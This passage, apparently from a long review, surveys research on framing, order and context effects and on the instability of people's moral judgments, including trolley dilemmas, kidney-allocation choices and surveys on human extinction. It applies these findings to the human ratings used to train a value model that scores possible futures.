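Full descriptions cut the framing effect from 23.7 percentage points to 9.9. Mandel is therefore partly right, since missing information accounts for more than half of the usual effect. But the remaining effect is still large enough to matter, and because both options were fully described, it is hard to attribute to people reading the numbers as "at least" that many.

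In the last two rows, the wording stayed fixed at "saved", but changing which outcomes appeared moved the share choosing the gamble from 11.3% to 62.0%. That is twice the size of the standard framing effect, even though no description contained a false statement. This is more worrying for anyone who writes descriptions, because a summary of a future can similarly mention the 90% of people who are well fed and leave out the 10% who are hungry. Readers can work out the missing number, but they seem to give it less weight than one they have read.

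DeKay compared several explanations of these results. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people reduce the numbers to a simple gist, such as "some people will be saved" against "maybe nobody will be". Another account holds that they notice whether each description is positive, negative or mixed. Both explain why it matters which outcomes are mentioned, but neither in its existing form predicts a framing effect for complete descriptions. The only version that does treats "400 people will not be saved" as sounding less bad than "no people will be saved". Using this version, DeKay estimated that the first phrase reduces the framing effect to 39% of its standard size, and the observed figure was 42%. The estimate came from the same data and DeKay had not registered this version in advance, so the close match is weak evidence. The version also did best on the data from an earlier experiment, which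 is stronger evidence.

### What a choice of words implies

A listener may learn something from a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent sentences. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent only if the choice between them supports no inference that matters to the decision. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only when the descriptions are information equivalent, not just logically equivalent.

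Labeling beef "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than that, while labeling it "25% fat" suggests that beef is usually less fatty. A shopper who knows little about beef could sensibly use either hint as evaluability information, since it gives a rough idea of the normal value.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether people who are better at picking up hints in wording are more affected by framing. Participants read a report on school mathematics research that stated either that girls do as well as boys or that boys do as well as girls. Both statements claim equality, but each treats the group named second as the standard. Participants then said which gender was naturally better at maths. Among those who didn't cite the statements as an influence, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, and 35% did after reading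 the reverse. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

A separate task measured how well participants could infer a fictional journalist's beliefs from the order in which the journalist named two invented groups. Participants who had favoured the group named second in the report gave the expected answer 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. The link held for groups with no stereotype about maths. The correlation is modest and the question was about a matter of fact, so the result doesn't show that inference explains the disease problem. It is, however, evidence against the idea that framing affects only people who aren't paying attention to language.

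McDonald and colleagues reply that this defence has to be made case by case and wouldn't change the measured size of any effect. A sensible inference can also be wrong. A friend who says "75% lean" may have a reason for choosing those words, but an experimenter assigns them at random, so they carry no information about the beef. Similarly, raters who read that a future society is "90% employed" may infer that this is high for such a society. They are right if a writer chose the phrase for that reason, but wrong if a template inserted it. The model receives only the text and the rating in both cases.

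### Sensitivity and bias

In *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability*, giving participants a base rate made them more sensitive to magnitude but did not reduce the bias from positive or negative wording. This suggests that framing does not work only by hinting at what is normal. If it did, telling people what is normal should have weakened the effect. In a second experiment, which varied the base rate, ratings depended heavily on how a number compared with the base rate and to some extent on its absolute size.

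A simple formula shows why sensitivity and bias are separate problems:

rating = a + b × magnitude + c × wording

Here wording is 1 for a positive description and 0 for a negative one. Low evaluability makes b too small, so large differences have little effect on judgments. Framing makes c differ from zero, so every positively worded scenario is judged more favorably. The base rate raised b but did not change c.

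Suppose one medical treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 80%, and positive wording adds 1 point to any rating. Without a base rate, people might rate them 5.5 and 6 when the results are worded as successes, and 4.5 and 5 when they are worded as failures. The worse treatment is then rated higher if only it gets the positive wording (5.5 against 5). With a base rate of 70%, the ratings might be 4.5 and 7 for successes, and 3.5 and 6 for failures. The better treatment is now rated higher under any combination of wordings, but positive wording still adds a full point. That would still be enough to reverse the ranking of two treatments that work for 69% and 70% of patients.

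*The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* suggests that the two problems may come from two ways of processing a description, one that takes in the gist and is open to framing, and another that uses the exact numbers. This fits fuzzy-trace theory, but the experiments did not test that theory against others. Whether or not this explanation is right, giving raters typical, best and worst values, as the theory of evaluability recommends, can help with sensitivity but should not be expected to help with wording.

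Wording needs a separate remedy. Stating both the positive and the negative figure each time helps, but in DeKay's experiment about two-fifths of the effect remained. Developers could also write each future in every combination of positive and negative wordings and average the ratings, but a description with 10 such attributes has 1,024 versions. Picking the wording of each attribute at random for each future would be more practical, and would keep the better-sounding words from going mostly to one kind of future.

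## Experiments and records on the order of presentation

Even when developers balance the wording of scenarios, the order in which raters read them can affect their judgments in three ways. Answering one question can change a rater's answer to a later one, perhaps because people want to be consistent. An earlier item can shift the standard raters use to judge the next, so that a good future looks ordinary after an excellent one. Raters can also favor an option because of its position in a pair or row, even when all the options are identical.

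### Moral dilemmas in two orders

In their second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill gave people the same dilemmas in two opposite orders and asked them to rate their agreement with the proposed action from −5 to +5. One series began with the trolley problem. In the second dilemma, a brain scan that would kill a healthy person could save five dying patients, and in the third, removing a healthy person's organs could save them. Average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that dilemma came first but 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the scan and the organ removal hardly changed.

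Those figures come from a reanalysis by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*. Petrinovich and O'Neill had tested whether order changed the overall pattern of answers, and found a clear effect only in a series made up entirely of trolley cases. Testing a single dilemma is more sensitive, but choosing the test after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. The trolley result in the mixed series, from 59 participants, only just reached the usual 5% significance level.

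Later experiments strengthen the evidence that order changes judgments. Wiegmann and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Lanteri and others that compared the trolley problem with the footbridge case, where the only way to save five people is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. When the trolley problem came first, 94% of participants found diverting the trolley acceptable, compared with 78% when it came after the footbridge case. Just under half found pushing the person acceptable, whichever case came first.

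### Professional philosophers

Philosophers know these cases well and get paid to think about them consistently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether this protects them from order effects. According to a survey of the research, *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, they compared 324 philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. One measure was how often people gave diverting the trolley and pushing the person the same moral rating:

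| Group | Same rating, diverting first | Same rating, pushing first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

Among 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

People who see the footbridge case first may learn something from it that they then apply to the trolley case, so a difference between them and people who see the trolley case first wouldn't prove that anyone was irrational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, provide evidence against this defence. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew about trolley problems and the main principle philosophers use to explain them,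 so they had little to learn from seeing one more case, but their order effects were no smaller.

Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Across both groups, diverting the trolley averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad. Pushing averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, a much smaller but statistically significant shift.

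Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effects didn't shrink. Expertise and having a stable opinion beforehand didn't reduce the effects either. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases equally when the diverting case came first, compared with 56% when it came second. The comparison between philosophers and other academics was large enough to detect even a small difference, but comparisons among subgroups of philosophers were less sensitive.

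The same people also answered two problems like the disease problem, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, a gap at least as large as the other academics showed. On the second problem, answers moved towards those people usually give under the opposite wording, which they had just seen. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that Mandel's explanation of framing does not easily account for this. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", they should presumably read it that way in the second problem too.

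Order may also influence which principles people endorse. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. This would explain why pushing is worse than diverting, since the trolley stops only because it hits the person who was pushed. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that, after seeing all the cases, 62% of philosophers who had seen diverting first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen pushing first. When a second pair of cases favoured the same conclusion, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that philosophers' skill shows mainly in finding principles to justify judgments they have already made.

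This would be a more serious problem than unstable ratings, because everyone had seen the same cases by the time they answered. But the 2015 study didn't reproduce the result. Endorsement was 59% among philosophers who saw diverting first and 62% among those who saw it second. Few participants were in conditions close to the original ones, so the original result may still be right. It needs another replication attempt before anyone relies on it.

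### Why the influence runs mostly one way

In these studies, people judge the trolley problem more harshly if they see the footbridge case first, but seeing the trolley problem first does little to make them more lenient about the footbridge case. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* compares the pattern to a ratchet that lets later judgments become stricter but not laxer. The survey found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but concluded that the effect is probably real.

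Wiegmann and colleagues showed that order can strongly affect judgments. They used a series of five cases, from pushing a person to diverting a train, each only slightly different from the next. Fifty students rated from 1 to 6 whether someone should act in each case. Half started with pushing and half with diverting. Another 100 people rated one case each.

| Case | Judged alone | Diverting first | Pushing first |
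|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a person | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Diverting the train | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

Of the 20 students who began by rejecting pushing, 17 still rejected diverting at the end of the series. Of the 17 who started from the other end and approved of diverting, 11 had switched to disapproval by the time they reached pushing. The small steps probably helped the initial disapproval persist, though the experiment didn't include a version with larger steps for comparison.

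The asymmetry may arise because people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. Someone who rejects pushing may think "you must not kill an innocent person", and this principle also rules out diverting the train. Someone who approves of diverting may not have formed any principle to apply later. Another possible explanation is that the thought of pushing someone to their death is upsetting, and the feeling lingers when people judge the next case.

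A third account concerns what each case draws attention to. People who read about diverting a trolley usually focus on how pulling the lever saves five people. In the footbridge case, the only way to save anyone is through the victim's death, so people can't ignore it in the same way. After reading that case, they notice that pulling the lever also leads to a death.

Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tested the emotional account by replacing the people with teacups, since few people get upset about a broken teacup. They first reproduced the usual asymmetry with 162 participants and human victims. Then 311 others considered whether to break one teacup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing the cup at a toy truck. Order still mattered, but now in both directions. Diverting became less acceptable after throwing (d =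 0.45), and throwing became more acceptable after diverting (d = 0.27).

This is evidence against emotion as the only cause, but the attention account doesn't predict an effect in both directions either. When the experimenters asked 333 other people whether breaking the cup violated a household rule, order had no detectable effect. People may find it easier to answer consistently when asked whether an act breaks a rule than when asked what someone should do.

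People who rate futures will mostly be answering the less steady kind of question. The trolley results suggest that if they begin with a future they firmly reject, such as a permanent dictatorship, they may also judge a later future with a strong but accountable world government more harshly. Nobody in these experiments judged futures, so it is unknown whether the effect would run one way, as with people, or both ways, as with teacups.

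### How a set of items gives a rating its meaning

When people judge diverting the trolley more harshly after considering the pushing case, their later judgment moves towards the earlier one, which psychologists call assimilation. In the opposite effect, called contrast, the later judgment moves away from the earlier one. For example, *Categorization reduces the effect of context on hedonic preference* (2009) reports that things seem less pleasant when they follow better-liked things. Telling people that the earlier items belonged to a different category weakened the influence of context on their preferences.

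Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory explains how contrast arises from a whole set of items. In the theory, a person's judgment of an item depends on two numbers between 0 and 1. The range value R is how far the item lies between the lowest and highest items in the set. The frequency value F is its rank, expressed as the share of the set that falls below it. The judgment is a weighted average of the two:

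J = wR + (1 − w)F

Suppose that raters score futures from 0 to 10 on life expectancy alone, that w is 0.5, and that each batch contains six futures. If F is the share of the other five futures that a given future beats, the theory predicts these ratings for a future in which people live to 90:

| Life expectancies in the batch | R | F | Rating of the 90-year future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 65, 70, 75, 90, 110 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 |
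| 60, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 60, 65, 70, 75, 90, 160 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

The first two batches have the same worst and best futures, so telling raters what those are would not remove the difference in ratings. In the second batch, the future where people live to 100 gets a 7. A value model trained on ratings from both batches would treat the two futures rated 7 as equally good, and would learn a rating between 4 and 7 for the 90-year future.

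Parducci's *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* describes a 1968 experiment in which people won small sums by turning over cards and rated their satisfaction with each result from 1 to 7. In one condition the sums ran from 1 to 21 cents, and most were near the top of the range. In the other they ran from 7 to 27 cents, and most were near the bottom. People won 14 cents a turn on average in both conditions, but their average satisfaction was 4.5 in the first and 3.4 in the second. With w set to 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

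The theory also predicts that improving some outcomes can lower the average rating. If half of the 21-cent wins in the first condition became 30-cent wins, people would earn more, but the wider range would lower the ratings of the other wins, and the predicted average satisfaction would fall from 4.5 to 4.0. Similarly, adding one exceptionally good future to a batch could make raters score all the others lower without changing their minds about any of them.

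Parducci found the same pattern in judgments of the size of squares and the sweetness of drinks, so it is probably not specific to money. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* tested the theory against several rivals and found that only this theory consistently explained how people rated salaries. Theories based only on rank couldn't explain why changing the lowest and highest salaries also changed the ratings. People seemed to differ systematically in which salaries they used for comparison, which suggests that they judge salaries partly against ones they already have in mind. People rating possible futures may likewise compare them with ones they know from novels or the news.

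### Asylum cases and a music competition

Judgments made in sequence outside the laboratory also depend on what came before. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one. They think the main cause is judges' mistaken belief that long runs of similar cases are unlikely, which leads them to expect a weak case after a strong one. They couldn't completely rule out contrast, in which an applicant looks weaker after a strong one, and which would produce nearly the same decisions. Court records also don't show who deserved asylum, so they can't be used to tell which individual decisions were wrong.

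At the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, a draw decides when each finalist plays. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that musicians who played on the first day of the final tended to finish lower. Because of the draw, better musicians couldn't have chosen later days. But finalists play a concerto written for the competition, and the orchestra may play it better by the end of the week, so the later performances could have been better even if the jury's standards never changed. An experimenter can rule this out by presenting identical material in different positions, which isn't possible in a live competition.

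### Identical stockings

In a study published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Asking raters is therefore a poor way to find out whether position influenced them.

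The favoured position varies between settings. In Japanese supermarkets, Nakajima and colleagues found that shoppers took slightly more items from the right of a shelf, with 29% coming from the rightmost of four rows and 21% from the leftmost. An earlier study in Californian supermarkets found that 71% of items came from the middle two rows. In a mock shop, each participant wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm so that they would reach with the other. Those using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, and those using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost.

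A habit of reading one side first might explain a preference between two descriptions on a screen, but reaching can't. Because the bias can change direction with the setting, developers need to vary which description appears on each side rather than subtract a fixed bonus from the one on the right. The same applies to AI judges, which also show position bias.

### What counterbalancing removes

With counterbalancing, each pair of stockings would have spent equal time in every position and had the same expected share of choices, about 25%. No pair would have looked better than another, though the individual choices would still have been arbitrary.

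The choice of orders matters when raters judge scenarios in sequence. Five scenarios can come in 120 orders. A common shortcut uses only five, moving the first scenario to the end each time: ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB and so on. Every scenario then appears once in every position, but B comes straight after A in four of the five orders. If A is the footbridge case and B is the trolley problem, raters will judge B more harshly in most of the orders because they have just read A. Ten well-chosen orders are enough to make every scenario immediately follow every other equally often. Giving each rater a random order achieves roughly the same balance if there are enough raters.

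Even showing each order equally often doesn't recover the judgment that people would have made without the other scenarios. In the five-case experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, approval of diverting the train averaged 2.68 when people saw pushing first and 4.08 in the other order. The mean of these is 3.38, slightly on the disapproving side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5, but people who saw only that case gave it 4.45. Only 20 people judged the case alone, so the exact gap is uncertain. Averaging cancels an order effect only if some orders raise judgments as much as others lower them. Here, seeing pushing first lowered approval of diverting, with no matching rise in the other order.

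Counterbalancing can't remove a standard set by the whole batch either. The range-frequency formula has no term for order, so the 90-year future would get a 7 in the first batch in the table above and a 4 in the second, however the experimenter shuffled each batch. The experimenter could detect the problem only by changing which futures are in the batch.

Developers could therefore give each rater a different random selection of futures from the collection, so that no future is always judged alongside better or worse ones. They could also include a few identical futures in every batch and use differences in how raters score them to adjust the other scores. Both methods make scores more comparable within one collection. But if most futures in the collection are disasters, a mediocre one will still rank near the top of most batches, and the value model will learn to score it highly.

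## Repeated questioning of the same people

As the dispute over moral framing showed, a gap between two groups gives only the minimum share of people who would change their answers. Suppose 70 of 100 people approve of an action under one wording, and 50 of another 100 similar people approve under a second. If all of them could somehow answer both versions afresh, very different patterns would produce the same 20-point gap:

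| Pattern | Approve under both | Approve under the first only | Approve under the second only | Approve under neither | Total who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible changes | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Answers to the two wordings unrelated | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Most possible changes | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |

To tell these patterns apart, an experimenter has to give both wordings to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did in 2021 for four types of moral framing effect.

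People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked it twice, so someone who changes their answer under a second wording might have done so even if the wording had stayed the same.

One solution is to ask many questions under each version. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes an experiment in which 1,745 people judged 21 variants of a wartime dilemma, with different numbers of soldiers saved and civilians sacrificed. They then judged the same 21 again after a change in who was willing to take part. The paper predicted that people who changed their judgments between the two sets would still be consistent within each. Willingness matters morally, so this was not a framing effect in the strict sense, but the same design would work for equivalent wordings. It would distinguish people who respond to the wording, and so contradict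 themselves only between sets, from erratic people, who contradict themselves within a set.

### The same dilemma a week later

A more direct solution is to repeat the question unchanged. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, 6–8 days apart. In each dilemma, an agent could sacrifice one person to save others, and participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

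About half the ratings (49%) changed. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. This share ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs to 20% for a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. The average reversal covered 3.56 points, which is more than a small shift around the middle of the scale. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the neutral midpoint.

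The reversals were spread across many participants. While 46% never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma and 16% on two. These figures are close to the roughly 40%, 40% and 16% expected if everyone had a 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma.

Changed answers would not be a concern if people had thought of good reasons for them. To check whether they had, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. Changes made for reasons should last, but people who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again. In the third round, 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about at least one. These people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes, which is roughly their share of the sample. Self-reports are weak evidence about causes, but these results don't suggest that reflection explains most of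 the instability.

Judgments about killing one person to save five seem about as stable as other moral judgments, even though the dilemmas are hard by design. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 that earlier researchers had found for various measures of moral judgment. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared such dilemmas directly with two questionnaires about general moral views and found similar stability for all three.

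### Who gets the kidney

Developers usually ask raters to choose between two options rather than rate one act. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how stable such choices are. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

Six pairs appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. Three were meant to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. In one of the divisive pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but was obese, had no dependants and had waited three years. Boerstler and colleagues varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of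 the features to make participants less likely to recognise a pair.

They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 and 52. For each person and pair, they counted how often the person departed from the answer he or she gave most often:

| Repeated pairs | Share of choices for the more popular patient | Average departures from a person's usual answer |
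|---|---|---|
| First study, three obvious pairs | 99% or more | about 1% or less |
| First study, three pairs meant to divide people | 92%, 92%, 59% | 4.7%, 6.1%, 10.3% |
| Second study, three obvious pairs | 99% or more | 1% or less |
| Second study, three pairs meant to divide people | 72%, 63%, 53% | 12.1%, 14.2%, 13.6% |

Two of the pairs in the first study did not divide people. For the other four, Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of departures at roughly 10–18%, though no average they list for a single pair exceeds 14.2%. Individuals varied widely. Some split their answers to a pair evenly, while five of the 52 people in the second study never departed from their usual answer to any repeated pair.

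For the last pair in the table, the group split 53% to 47%, but the average person gave the same answer 86% of the time. Most of the disagreement was between people with fairly steady views. The group's split alone could not show this, because people choosing at random could produce a similar one.

### Why people waver

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice and could go back, but they went back less than 2% of the time. On divisive pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual answer (averages of 11.4 to 13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 to 10.0 seconds). Excluding quick answers did not make the remaining ones more stable.

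The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either. The patients differed on all five features in the three divisive pairs and in one obvious pair, yet people gave their usual answer to the obvious pair 99% of the time.

How close the choice was mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, with a weight for each feature, and used it to give every patient a priority score. People wavered more often when the two patients' scores were closer. For the divisive pairs, the correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.43. Part of this link could be an artifact of the method, because the choices used to estimate the weights seem to have included the repeated pairs. If so, wavering on a pair would itself have moved its two scores closer together.

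A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and again found that people were less stable on pairs that were difficult for them. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across pairs. People who took more features into account were also less stable. Slower answers were linked to instability too, but more weakly.

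If raters change their answers most often on close calls, their least reliable answers are also the most informative. Boerstler and colleagues point out that models rely mainly on difficult pairs to learn where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. A developer could get very stable data by asking only obvious questions, but would learn little about how people trade one feature against another.

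### One person, several models

To see whether people's general way of deciding had changed, and not just their answers to six pairs, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session. They then had each model predict a choice for every possible pair of patients, which in the second study meant 5.76 million pairs. Two models trained on different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of these pairs on average. (These figures are for random forests, a standard type of prediction model. A simpler type gave similar results.)

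Much of the disagreement arises because each model is fitted to only about 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and models fitted to two different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about 9 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement found in real people.

Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. The true difference between people's agreement with themselves and with strangers is probably larger, because each same-person model was trained on only one session and so contained more error than the models of different people, which were trained on all of each person's sessions.

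Boerstler and colleagues interpret the 9-point shortfall as evidence that people change how they decide. But people with stable priorities could also produce it if they answered close calls almost at random. Keswani and colleagues provide a better test, because if the answers were merely random, sessions a week apart should differ no more than sessions a day apart. They found that agreement between models fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was only −0.12, so the drift is real but small over two weeks.

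The people who were most stable on the repeated pairs tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell these explanations apart from choices alone. A developer would want to keep the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second.

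### A baseline for wording and order

A framing or order effect has to be measured against these rates of change, but the two lines of research count different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared one answer with another, while Boerstler and colleagues compared each answer with the person's usual one. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. The average across people is lower because some waver much more than others, and the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report implies about 20% for the divisive pairs. So if a fifth of raters change their choice when a hard question is reworded, the wording may have had no effect, though the same result would be remarkable on an obvious question.

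A wording effect can also be real when it is smaller than the baseline rate at which people change their answers. In DeKay's experiment with full descriptions, the wording moved the share choosing the gamble by only 9.9 points, but random changes go in both directions and would have left that share about the same. Suppose half of all raters prefer a certain future, and when they see the same wording twice, 10% of raters switch away from it and 10% switch to it. If a new wording makes 20% switch away and 6% switch to it, the share who change rises only from 20% to 26%, but the share who prefer that future falls from 50% to 36%. Counting the extra changers would put the effect at 6 points, although the group's preference shifted by 14. This net shift is also what a value model will learn, since balanced changes mostly average out.

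The kidney figures are an imperfect baseline for order effects because the patients changed sides between sessions. A person who always chose the patient on the left would appear to change their mind half the time. Subtracting these figures from the changes in a study of position bias would therefore remove some of the bias being studied. The sacrificial dilemmas give a cleaner baseline because their order stayed the same.

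Stability also doesn't rule out biases that are the same on every occasion. If every session describes a future as "90% employed", a rater may give it the same inflated score ten times.

### Memory and consistency

A person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make judgments look more stable than they are. Changing the names and shuffling the features in a scenario makes this less likely, but can't rule it out when sessions are a week or two apart. People who complete many sessions may also be more careful than those who drop out.

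People also change their answers to make them consistent. In the main experiment in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, 62% of the pairs got two different ratings. Participants then rated all the cases again, either one at a time as before or with both cases of a pair on one screen. A third group also saw their earlier ratings and had to say whether these were consistent. The scores below add up the differences between the two ratings across the five pairs, so 0 is perfect consistency and 25 is the maximum inconsistency:

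| Second round | Inconsistency in the first round | Inconsistency in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 5.11 | 3.68 |
| Cases shown together | 5.10 | 2.98 |
| Cases shown together, with earlier ratings and a question about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 |

Seeing the cases together helped clearly more than seeing them separately again, but adding a question about consistency made no statistically reliable difference. The top row matters most for studies that question the same people repeatedly, because that group's ratings moved closer together within one short experiment even though nobody in it saw two cases at once or heard anything about consistency.

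A study that gives the same people both wordings of a scenario may therefore underestimate the framing effect, because some will adjust their second answer to match their first. Consistent with this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that answers to a second disease-type problem moved towards those usually given under the first problem's wording. An experimenter can check for this by randomising which wording comes first and comparing only the first answers, which no earlier version has influenced. If the gap between wordings is larger in those first answers than between each person's two answers, seeing one version has affected answers to the other.

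People do not always become more consistent when they are questioned again. In *Fallible but improvable*, 30% of the inconsistent pairs stayed as inconsistent in the second round and 7% became more so, and some people kept inconsistencies they had openly recognised. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that they do, so raters may be poor at checking their own work. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found joint-separate reversals in judgments of sacrificial dilemmas even when the same people judged them both separately and side by side.

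Longer gaps between sessions would weaken people's memory of their earlier answers but also give them more time to change their minds for good reasons. Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. A rater who explains that she now cares less about waiting time has probably changed her view, while one who gives the same reasons for opposite choices probably has not.

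## Surveys on extinction, population size and other possible futures

Most of the scenarios discussed so far were much smaller in scale than the futures a value model would score. Two sets of surveys are closer in scale, one about human extinction and the other about the size and happiness of whole populations. The researchers were studying moral views, but they varied their descriptions and questions enough to show how much answers can change with presentation.

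### Killing 80% or killing everyone

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then said which difference was greater in terms of badness, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%.

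The first difference covers four times as many deaths as the second, so someone who cares mainly about the deaths should pick it. Survivors could rebuild after the smaller catastrophe, which is a reason to pick the second difference for someone who cares mainly about humanity's future. Parfit thought the second difference was greater but correctly expected most people to disagree. In the main British sample, 83% of those who read the plain version gave the expected ranking, and only 23% of these thought the second difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues describe this minority as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

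Other participants read altered versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | What changed | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | The catastrophes kill zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | People lose the ability to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term | A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
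| Utopia | Unless everyone dies, humanity gets a very long future, better than today in every way | 77% | 67% |

Every altered version differed significantly from the plain one, except the sterilisation version in the United States. Among Oxford students, the utopia version raised the share from 37% to 77%.

These percentages leave out people who gave an unexpected ranking, which could distort the comparison if the versions produced different numbers of them. Among the Oxford students, 66% gave the expected ranking in the plain version and 85% in the utopia version. But even if everyone left out is counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share of students who do find it uniquely bad is 24% in the plain version and 65% in the utopia version. The British shares are 19% and 67%.

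### New facts and new emphasis

Few of these changes are framing effects, because most of the versions describe different events. One is about zebras instead of people, and in another people are sterilised rather than killed. The utopia version adds facts about the future, including an end to war, crime and depression, which give people a good reason to change their answer. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, Americans on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one judged extinction to be worse. Readers of the plain version had to imagine the future for themselves, and many probably imagined an ordinary one.

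The long-term version comes closest to framing. It added that humanity has no future if everyone dies, which already follows from the plain description, and that survivors might recover from the smaller catastrophe, which some readers may have doubted. Readers could also take the reminder as a hint about what the researchers considered important. The version is best described as emphasis framing with a little added information, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In a clean test of framing, one group would read that a catastrophe kills 80% of people and another that 20% survive. None of the main experiments included such a pair.

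Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing the risk of human extinction and similar disasters their most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% in the utopia version, a difference that chance could explain. Their settled views may have made them less susceptible to the utopia description, but the share also had little room to rise from 86%.

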